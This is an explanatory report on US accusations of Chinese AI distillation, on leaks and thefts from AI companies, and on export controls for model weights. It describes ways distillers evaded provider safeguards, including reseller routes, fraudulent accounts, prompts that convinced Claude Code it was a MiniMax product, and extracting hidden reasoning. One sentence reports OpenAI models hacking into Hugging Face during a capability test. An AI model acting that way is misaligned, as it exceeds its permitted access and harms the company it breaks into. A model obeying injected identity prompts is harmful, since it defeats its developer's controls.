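On 8 September 2026 the US government made its own accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

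The agencies list what each company wanted. DeepSeek's targets included legal work, creative writing and the ability to act as an agent. Moonshot AI mainly wanted software engineering, mathematics and material for post-training. Alibaba also sought customer-service dialogue and image creation, and StepFun improved its coding. MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to develop its own software, and inserted instructions meant to convince the tool that it was a MiniMax product.

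The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", which pass on requests from places where the American companies do not sell. Other requests went through cloud providers or through marketplaces that automatically hide who the user is. If a developer blocked one route, the software switched to another. Teams also saved money by sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

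According to the agencies, distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, and the Chinese government likely knows about it. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show that the companies thought the answers were worth a lot of effort, but they don't show how much the companies' models improved. The agencies do not explain the basis for their judgement about the government. US intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55–80%, and the government could know about a campaign without having ordered it.

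Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, considered the agencies' sharpest criticism to be their attack on DeepSeek's famously low training cost of $5.6 million. The agencies call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek had already stated that the figure covered only the final training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. Adding the purchase price of the answers would hardly change the total. Anthropic's mid-range models cost $15 per million output tokens in 2025, so a billion tokens cost $15,000, and the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February report about $4,500. The agencies' criticism is stronger if they mean what American companies spent to develop the abilities in the first place.

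### Source models that came too late

According to the agencies' advisory, DeepSeek distilled 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But at least eight of the 12 came out after DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later released new versions of both, which could explain some of the later models on the list.

| Source model | Released | DeepSeek version that could have used it |
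|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023–2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1 update, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, at the earliest |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

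If "V3" includes V3.1 and V3.2, every model on the list could have contributed to some version. The stated period is still wrong, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 did not exist in mid-2025. The agencies may have combined evidence from different times under one heading. They seem to have done the same with MiniMax. Its M2 came out in October 2025, a month before Gemini 3 Pro, one of its supposed sources.

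Of the models the advisory lists, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller relative were available in time to train the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous. None of these was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 was a reasoning model and would have been the obvious teacher, but the agencies do not list it. The advisory therefore offers little evidence that R1 learned to reason from American models.

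Moonshot AI's list includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use them for almost any purpose. Learning from this model broke no access restriction, so it hardly belongs in a list of restricted American technology. The agencies' most important claim about Moonshot AI, that it extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, is more plausible. Fable 5 appeared in June 2026 and K3 in July, which left little time for pre-training but enough for a late round of adjustment. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days after the advisory, mentions one distillation case, possibly the same one, that involved its Fable or Mythos models.

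These errors make the advisory's details less reliable, but they do not disprove its main accusation, for which Anthropic and OpenAI have separately given evidence. However, the agencies may have taken some of their information from those same companies.

### Replies from China

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American ones, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also said that some US firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson instead attributed China's progress to "high-level technological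 self-reliance and strength". Neither the commerce ministry's statement nor the spokesperson's reply addressed the fraudulent accounts.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory. A year earlier, when the journal *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1, the company wrote that V3's pre-training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, but said it had not added such answers on purpose. DeepSeek's statement was about pre-training, whereas Anthropic's accusations mostly concern material suited to post-training.

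The commerce ministry is right that distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic itself calls it a widely used and legitimate way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The ministry's comparison with American firms is weaker, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models under licences that let others build on them, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. The objection is to distilling without permission and using false accounts to get around the ban. Some of the advisory's language about aggressive and malicious distillation obscures this.

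### How much distillation contributes

Published experiments show that distillation can teach some skills efficiently. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google model. Its score on 30 difficult math competition problems rose from 27% to 50%. In DeepSeek's R1 paper, a model of the same size scored 47% on those problems after reinforcement learning without a teacher, and 73% when it was trained on R1's answers instead.

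Earlier work found much less benefit. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of these models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but tests of knowledge and ability showed that the models had mostly learned its style. They improved little on tasks that the training answers did not cover.

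The two results are compatible. A student model that already has the necessary knowledge from pre-training can quickly learn to use it in longer reasoning, while one without that knowledge learns to sound knowledgeable. Chinese developers have strong base models, so they are well placed to benefit. However, none of these experiments involved a frontier model, and only the accused companies could measure the effect on theirs by training the same model with and without the American models' answers.

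US officials have used the supposed dependence to argue that Chinese developers cannot win. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued in a memo that models built this way rest on fragile foundations, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "they can never get ahead of us", ABC News reported. A student model that only imitates will struggle to surpass its teacher, but one that learns from several teachers, keeps only answers that pass a test and then trains with reinforcement learning can do better than any of them.

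Anthropic's new defences may provide a better test. If they work as well as the company claims, and its competitors introduce similar ones, developers that depend on distillation should fall further behind. It is too early to tell whether they will. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, only three weeks after Anthropic announced the defences, so it could have collected any answers it needed before the announcement.

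### Defences against distillation

A developer cannot refuse to answer its customers, so it has to recognise imitators, give them less to learn from, or make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic's measures in February included automatic detection of suspicious patterns, information-sharing with other companies, and stricter identity checks for educational users, security researchers and start-ups, groups that imitators had often posed as. The agencies recommend watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits.

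Sharing information helps because imitators spread their requests over many providers. One company may see a few hundred accounts that look ordinary, whereas several companies and cloud providers together might see the same payment cards and prompts recurring across their services. The agencies call for such cooperation, and Kratsios promised in April that the government would share intelligence on the campaigns with American developers.

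In October 2026 Anthropic announced stronger protection for Claude's hidden reasoning. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that imitators now collect 90–99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying they extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. These ranges are equivalent, so the reduction probably applies to the reasoning, and imitators can still collect final answers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so its figures omit any imitators that stay hidden.

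Every defence risks hurting honest customers. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. If that is a share of all requests, a service that handles a billion requests a day could still wrongly block up to a million a day. Hiding the model's reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check how it reached its answer.

The agencies' most unusual recommendation is that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected imitators, so that a model trained on those answers learns less from them. Weiss's plan to supply the KGB with faulty chips worked in a similar way. Imitators can test the answers, however, and the advisory describes quality checks that Chinese companies use to detect such countermeasures. A developer that alters answers would also be selling worse ones to any honest customer it suspected by mistake, and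 the customer might never find out.

Imitators have found sources of a model's answers that are harder to close off. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of another outlet's report, describes companies that secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, or bought records of conversations from resellers. The purchased conversations may have come from real users doing ordinary work. If so, no check on customer behavior would flag them, and Anthropic would have to stop the reseller instead.

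### Espionage, breach of contract or neither

Most of what the American companies describe is a breach of contract. Their terms forbid using answers to train competing models, and Anthropic's also exclude customers in China. Fortune (2026) wrote that Anthropic had accused the three Chinese developers of violating corporate law, but the company's post mentions only its terms of service and regional restrictions. In practice, Anthropic closes the accounts involved. Even a contract claim could be difficult, because the person who accepted the terms may have been a reseller, and a developer that bought answers from the reseller may have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic would then have to argue that the developer induced the reseller to break its contract, and it would probably have to enforce any judgment in China.

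Some of the methods are crimes however the answers are used. ClawBeat mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained keys to Anthropic's API. Copyright law is less useful, because in the US it protects only works with a human author. Fortune reported in June 2026 that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. That gap has become part of the debate over whether using a model counts as an export.

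The Economic Espionage Act applies only to trade secrets, and an answer sold to any paying customer is hard to call secret. The Act also does not treat reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) as an improper way to learn a secret. An American developer could reply that collecting answers in bulk is different. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used software to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking enough quotes could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, even though anyone could look up a single quote. The developer would have a stronger case over hidden reasoning, because it deliberately withholds that reasoning and an imitator has to trick the model into revealing it.

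Economic espionage also requires that the thief intend or know that a foreign government will benefit, a condition Line X obviously met. The US agencies claim only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the distillation. DeepSeek's requests for replies that avoid censored topics don't prove that the government was more involved, because every company that offers a chatbot in China has to satisfy the censors. On the public evidence, the Chinese developers broke their suppliers' rules for their own commercial benefit, and their government did not stop them.

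## What the known cases show was taken

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, and no frontier developer or government has confirmed one since. Such a theft may be hard to see, because a thief who copies the weights may leave no record like the one left by distilling a model, which requires sending every question to the owner's servers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats, described a state's theft of weights as a hypothetical scenario, and as far as the public knows, it still is. But people have taken many other things from AI companies, and have twice leaked weights that a developer had shared with outsiders.

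### Weights that leaked

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It published a paper on how it had trained them but gave the weights only to researchers who applied. About a week later, an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download all four models, about 235 gigabytes in total. Meta asked websites to remove copies, with little effect. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June asking how it had assessed the risk of a leak. In July Meta let anyone download the next version, Llama 2. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker, and there is no sign that a state was involved.

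The other leak came from a customer of Mistral, a French developer. In January 2024 someone uploaded a model with 70 billion parameters under the name "miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built by training Llama 2 further, and said that the leaked copy was compressed and watermarked. He did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the customer. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand that the files be removed.

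The International AI Safety Report distinguishes theft from leakage, so its finding is consistent with these two cases. Nobody had to break into Meta or Mistral, because both had given the files to people outside the company. Neither model was at the frontier, so a state would have gained little by stealing it. Both developers found out only because the leakers published the files. A recipient who quietly passed a copy to an intelligence service would have broken the same rules, and the developer might never have known.

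### The breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and adapts models for more than 10,000 business customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone had used internal credentials to get into customer accounts. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the intrusion to a well-known criminal group motivated by money. The group took billing information and, from a limited number of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets here are credentials that let people and programs log in.

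Later that month, attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. On 24 October they used this access to reach the machines and run their own program. They obtained invoices, datasets and other AI-related data. One insider put the total at tens of thousands of files. Fireworks has not identified the attackers in this second breach.

Fireworks has not explained what it means by "incomplete models". The phrase could describe a model saved partway through training, some of a finished model's files, or code and settings without any weights. If it means either of the first two, criminals stole weights in October 2026, though probably not those of a frontier model. Fireworks' customers include companies such as Notion, which used it to run open-weight models. A customer's private model on such a service is likely to be an open-weight model with some extra training.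 A thief would gain the results of that training, and perhaps traces of the customer's data, but could download the original model for free.

Criminals also have an easier way to profit from models. Greig describes a tactic called LLMjacking, in which hackers take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. They need no chips and don't have to move large files. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million at some companies before they cut off the access. Fireworks said its own breaches were part of this wider series of attacks.

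In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026).

### Conversations and emails

The New York Times revealed in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee discussion forum. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The stolen material therefore falls under training methods, although nobody outside the company can tell whether a rival could use any of it.

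OpenAI's managers told their staff and board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. Their reasons were that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and that they believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China from stealing its secrets. OpenAI has not published its evidence that the hacker acted privately. Even if he did, a state service could presumably have reached the forum too.

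The evidence of a state's involvement is much stronger in a case at Microsoft, though this was ordinary espionage against a company that also develops AI. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers had guessed the password of an old test account and read the emails of senior managers and of security and legal staff. The US and British governments say the group belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service. At first the hackers were looking for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft said in January that it had no evidence that they had accessed its AI systems, and in March that they had also reached some of its source code.

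### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of confidential documents about chips and data centres. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google in California as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on joining thousands of chips into a single supercomputer. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied the documents, which covered this technology, to his personal Google account.

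According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents described the Tensor Processing Unit, a chip Google designed for AI, and Google's systems built from graphics processors. They also covered the software that lets chips communicate and coordinates thousands of them in one training run, and a network card Google developed for its supercomputers. None of this was model weights, and anyone who used the documents would still have had to obtain the chips and train a model.

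Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them, according to an account of the trial by The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business. The government counted 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, Courthouse News reports in *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets.

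The uploads began the same month Ding first spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. Rongshu soon offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month, and he accepted without leaving Google. In August 2022 the chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge no longer was once someone had left the company.

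In 2023 Ding left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. He got it into MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme that normally pays $300,000 for a 7% stake. Prosecutors said he had set up an email account in a Google vice president's name to give himself a reference. At an event for investors in Beijing that November, he presented a slide in which he promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform for China.

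That autumn he also approached parts of the Chinese state. He told MiraclePlus's founder that a state-owned company in Shanghai was willing to invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus. His list of prospective customers included a state-owned supercomputer maker, and he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. In late December someone told Google about his presentation. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

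Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they extended the charges to seven categories of secrets, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. His lawyers argued that economic espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because section 1831, the economic espionage statute, contains no such requirement, Courthouse News reported. On this reading, a thief who acts alone can be guilty of economic espionage if he intends or knows that a foreign government will benefit.

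In January 2026 a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 20 August Chhabria overturned the convictions on the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

Most of the argument was about dates. Ding had finished copying by April 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies dated from September onwards. The prosecutors replied that a jury could infer he had planned to work with such bodies since May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

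The judge who acquitted Ding of economic espionage found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. According to the ruling, Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023 (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

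Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

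On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four investment entities that use MiraclePlus's Chinese name. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions targets foreigners involved in significant thefts of trade secrets. The department therefore did not need to show the link to the Chinese government that the court had found unproven. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that China strongly objected.

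It is doubtful that Google's technology helped anyone in China much. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anybody, or even opened them after the upload. An expert witness hired by the defence thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild the system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. His opinion fits the history of stolen designs, which thieves often lacked the skill to use. But Ding had worked on these systems himself, so the documents would have been more useful to him than to a stranger.

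He also had to look for state partners after taking the material, whereas the officers of Line X started with a list of what their government wanted.

### The cases by target

| Target | Case | Route | Evidence of a state's hand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Leak after a limited release to researchers | None public | Copies spread, and Meta released the next version openly |
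| Weights | Mistral's "miqu", January 2024 | Leak by a customer's employee | None public | Mistral confirmed the leak and asked for credit |
| Possibly weights, plus data and keys | Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Internal credentials, then a cloud provider | None public; a criminal group carried out the first breach | Fireworks notified customers and the police |
| Training methods | OpenAI's forum, early 2023 | Break-in to messaging systems | None public; OpenAI suspected a private individual | OpenAI told staff but not the public |
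| Chip and data-centre technology | Google, 2022–2023 | Insider | Talks with state bodies after the theft; judge found no proof of intent to benefit the state | Prison sentence of a year less a day; appeal pending |
| Emails and source code | Microsoft, 2023–2024 | Guessed password | Strong; US and British governments blame Russian intelligence | Microsoft disclosed the breach |
| Answers | Claude and other models, 2024–2026 | Fraudulent accounts | US agencies think China's government likely knew | Account closures and new defences |

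None of these cases involves both stolen weights and good evidence that a state was responsible. The people who leaked weights had no known link to a government, and the Russian hackers took emails and code. States may not have stolen weights yet, or they may have done so without the thefts becoming public. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the files publicly, and Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems on a stage, whereas a competent intelligence service would keep its theft secret.

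### What the silence can mean

If the public has heard of no theft, there may have been none, the owner may have missed it, or someone may be keeping it secret. How much the silence proves depends on two probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that the owner detects a theft, and *r* the chance that a detected theft becomes public. A theft that has happened then stays out of public view with probability

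1 − *d* × *r*

Suppose someone starts out thinking it as likely as not that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If *d* and *r* are both 0.3, 91% of thefts stay hidden, and hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only from 50% to about 48%. If *d* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.8, only 28% stay hidden, and the estimate should fall to about 22%. These values are only illustrations, but the known cases give some idea of which are more realistic.

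Ding's case suggests that *d* can be low even at a company with a large security staff. He made his first upload 19 months before Google understood what he had done. Google's systems recorded about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity, The Wire China reports, but Ding had pasted text into another app, which removed the labels that one of the monitoring programs looked for. In early December 2023 Google noticed 66 of his uploads and questioned him by video while he was in China. An intern was swiping his badge in California to make him appear to be at work. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the files, and the investigator closed the case. Google learned the rest only after the outside tip.

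Weights should be easier to protect than Ding's notes, because terabytes leaving a network attract more attention than PDF files. This advantage shrinks if the thief compresses the weights or hides them in normal traffic. A state with access to the monitoring system could also delete the records.

The chance that a theft would become public is probably low as well. OpenAI kept the forum intrusion from the public for more than a year, until people who knew about it talked to a newspaper. Fireworks announced its breaches within weeks, but the hackers had taken its customers' data. A developer that lost only its own weights would have no customers to notify. California's law does not require companies to report a quiet theft, and the regulators who receive reports under the European code need not publish them. A government that learned of the theft through its own spies would also want to keep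 it secret to protect them.

However, none of the cases above involves an intruder caught trying to reach a frontier model's weights. If a state had tried repeatedly to steal weights, some attempts would have failed, and some of those failures should have come to light over several years, as they do in other industries. Their absence is mild evidence that there have been few attempts, unless companies and governments also keep the failures secret.

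A company could provide better evidence that nothing had been stolen by keeping complete records of the data leaving the machines that hold its weights and letting outsiders examine them. It could also hire testers to try to copy a dummy file the same size as the weights. If its staff caught 19 of 20 attempts by testers as skilled as a state's hackers, a year without alarms would be much stronger evidence than it is now. The tests would also give a direct estimate of *d*.

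A theft that the owner missed would more likely come to light from the thief's side. A defector could bring documents, as Vetrov did from Line X, or an allied service could find the weights on a foreign server. If investigators could query a suspect model, they could compare the probabilities it assigns to possible next words with those of the original. Separately trained models rarely assign the same probabilities, even when they give the same answer. A close match on thousands of unusual prompts would therefore point to a copy, although further training by the thief would make the match less close.

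If the owner or a government already knows of a theft, an unsealed indictment, a regulator's report or testimony from a former employee could reveal it. Regulators could also publish the number of confirmed weight thefts that companies report each year, without naming the victims. A count of zero would not rule out undetected thefts, but it would make secrecy a much less likely explanation for the lack of public cases.

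## Export controls on the weights themselves

Trade secret law covers people who take weights without the owner's consent, but not owners who willingly send them abroad, for instance by selling a copy to a foreign customer. In January 2025 the United States introduced an export control requiring a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. Four months later the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the requirement, but left it in the regulations.

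### Lists, licences and exceptions

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports for national security and foreign policy reasons. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of these controls. It keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives each controlled item a code and specifies the destinations to which exports need a licence. Model weights have the code 4E091, in which the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.

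A company that wants to send a listed item to one of those destinations can apply for a licence or use a licence exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. The bureau decides applications under a published policy, such as a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or case-by-case review. In January 2026 it moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

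The rules also cover moving an item from one foreign country to another, or handing it to someone else within a foreign country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Many companies manage this risk with a technology control plan.

The foreign direct product rules also require a US licence for some goods made abroad with American technology, or with equipment that is itself a product of American technology. Miller & Chevalier describe a case from June 2026 in which the German company Bosch paid about $36 million. Two of its German subsidiaries had made sensors and automotive software with such equipment, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates would use them.

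Published technology is outside the system altogether. That exemption is the reason open-weight models escape the control on weights.

### What entry 4E091 covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is mostly about chips. It sets a quota of computing power for each of the many countries that are neither close allies nor under a US arms embargo. The rule also created export control entry 4E091, which covers the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Sending those parameters to any other country requires a licence.

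The bureau argued that weights are easier to divert than chips because anyone who gets them can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It also wrote that a terrorist group with the weights could have the model's full abilities permanently. It would therefore presume denial of license applications when the recipient or its parent company was based outside a short list of places.

The list consists of the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there can receive weights without a licence under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. They can store the weights in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. An American developer can therefore put its model in its own data centre in Brazil, but needs a licence to give a copy to a Brazilian bank.

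The bank could still use the model through an API, because the rule placed no new restrictions on API access. The government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 first made it a pressing question whether using a model can itself be an export.

The entry also covers foreign models. It treats a data centre abroad as a plant and its advanced chips as major components of that plant. If the chips are under US control, so are the weights produced by a large enough training run on them. A French developer that trained such a closed model in France on Nvidia chips would need an American licence to sell a copy to the Brazilian bank.

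Inside the United States, the licence requirement does not apply to deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed places. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory can therefore work with the weights without a licence. The exemption does not cover temporary contractors.

### Security conditions abroad

The AIA exception applies only if the recipient stores the weights in a facility that meets three sets of security conditions. The conditions are in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

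The first set of requirements covers the building and its computers. The data centre must meet standards associated with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest level for unclassified cloud services, and an outside assessor must confirm this every year. Server rooms must not have windows. The site needs either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.

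The second set concerns the weights themselves, which must be kept on devices that no other organisation uses. The operator must work out how much data each interface with access to the weights needs to send for its legitimate purpose, and prevent it from sending more. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, access must go through a narrow API that the operator has checked for ways to extract the model.

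For a model of 4 terabytes, the six-month test works out as

4,000 GB ÷ 182 days ≈ 22 GB per day

That is about 2 megabits per second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection. The conditions do not mention compression, which would shorten the theft, and they do not require the limit to be in hardware.

The third set is about staff. The operator may not give unescorted access to anyone who has worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an embargoed country. People who have worked for companies based there need extra vetting. The operator also needs a programme to detect insider threats.

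These conditions were due to take effect in January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule. They apply to storage abroad under the exception, so a developer that keeps its weights in the United States does not have to meet them, even though a foreign service could steal the weights there just as well.

### Counting the operations

A technical note to the entry explains how to count operations. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. That makes 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4. The total is

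*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The formula overstates the number of training operations for a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 100 billion of them per token would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. A dense model of the same size would need 20 times as many, well above the threshold.

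Fine-tuning and other later training also count toward the threshold. Another note covers developers who might try to stay below it by training a small model on a large one's answers. If more than a tenth of the training operations use unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer must add the operations that produced the data. If that model's weights are also unpublished, the operations that trained it count as well. The note would rarely apply to the distillation that Anthropic has described, since rough estimates put Claude's answers at about 2% or less of the imitators' training data.

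### Three models under the rule

The following three dense models are hypothetical. The results assume that no open-weight model has yet needed 10²⁶ operations to train, which was true when the bureau wrote the rule.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, closed | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Controlled |
| B, closed | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Below the threshold |
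| C, open-weight | 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | Exempt because published |

The developer of model A can store it in Norway or Brazil under the exception if the site is secure enough. It would probably not get a licence to sell a copy to a Brazilian company, and a licence to sell one to a Chinese company is even less likely. Model B needs no licence under this entry, although other rules forbid exports to certain users and for certain purposes. Anyone, including the Chinese army, can download model C.

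The release of model C also affects whether model A is controlled. The entry exempts any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open-weight model using the most efficient published methods. If matching C takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for closed models rises to that number and model A can be exported anywhere. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* also notes that the threshold can move this way.

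If a company trains C further and keeps the result closed, the new model remains exempt until the additional training exceeds 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever is higher. Here the limit would be 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The bureau described this exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one, but the entry compares models by the number of operations used to train them, not by their abilities. Suppose the developer of C had published a better training method and needed only 6 × 10²⁵ operations to match model A. The line would stay at 10²⁶, and A would remain controlled even though an equally good model was freely available. Conversely, a developer with secret methods could build the best model in the world with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and export it without a licence under this entry.

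### Why the threshold ages badly

The bureau chose computing power as a measure because it is a reasonable proxy for a model's ability and developers know how much they plan to use before training starts. It accepted that better measures might appear. In January 2025 the threshold was about twice the computing power used in the largest training runs, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), so the entry covered no existing model.

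As training runs grow, a fixed computing-power threshold covers more and more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Larger runs have recently increased effective computing power fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would go from half the threshold to 12.5 times the threshold in two years.

Better methods let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. If the requirement halves every eight months, as it did on average between 2012 and 2023, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in January 2027. A model with abilities that worried the bureau in 2025 could then be far below the threshold. Models can also give better answers by working on a problem for longer, and the entry does not count computing done after training.

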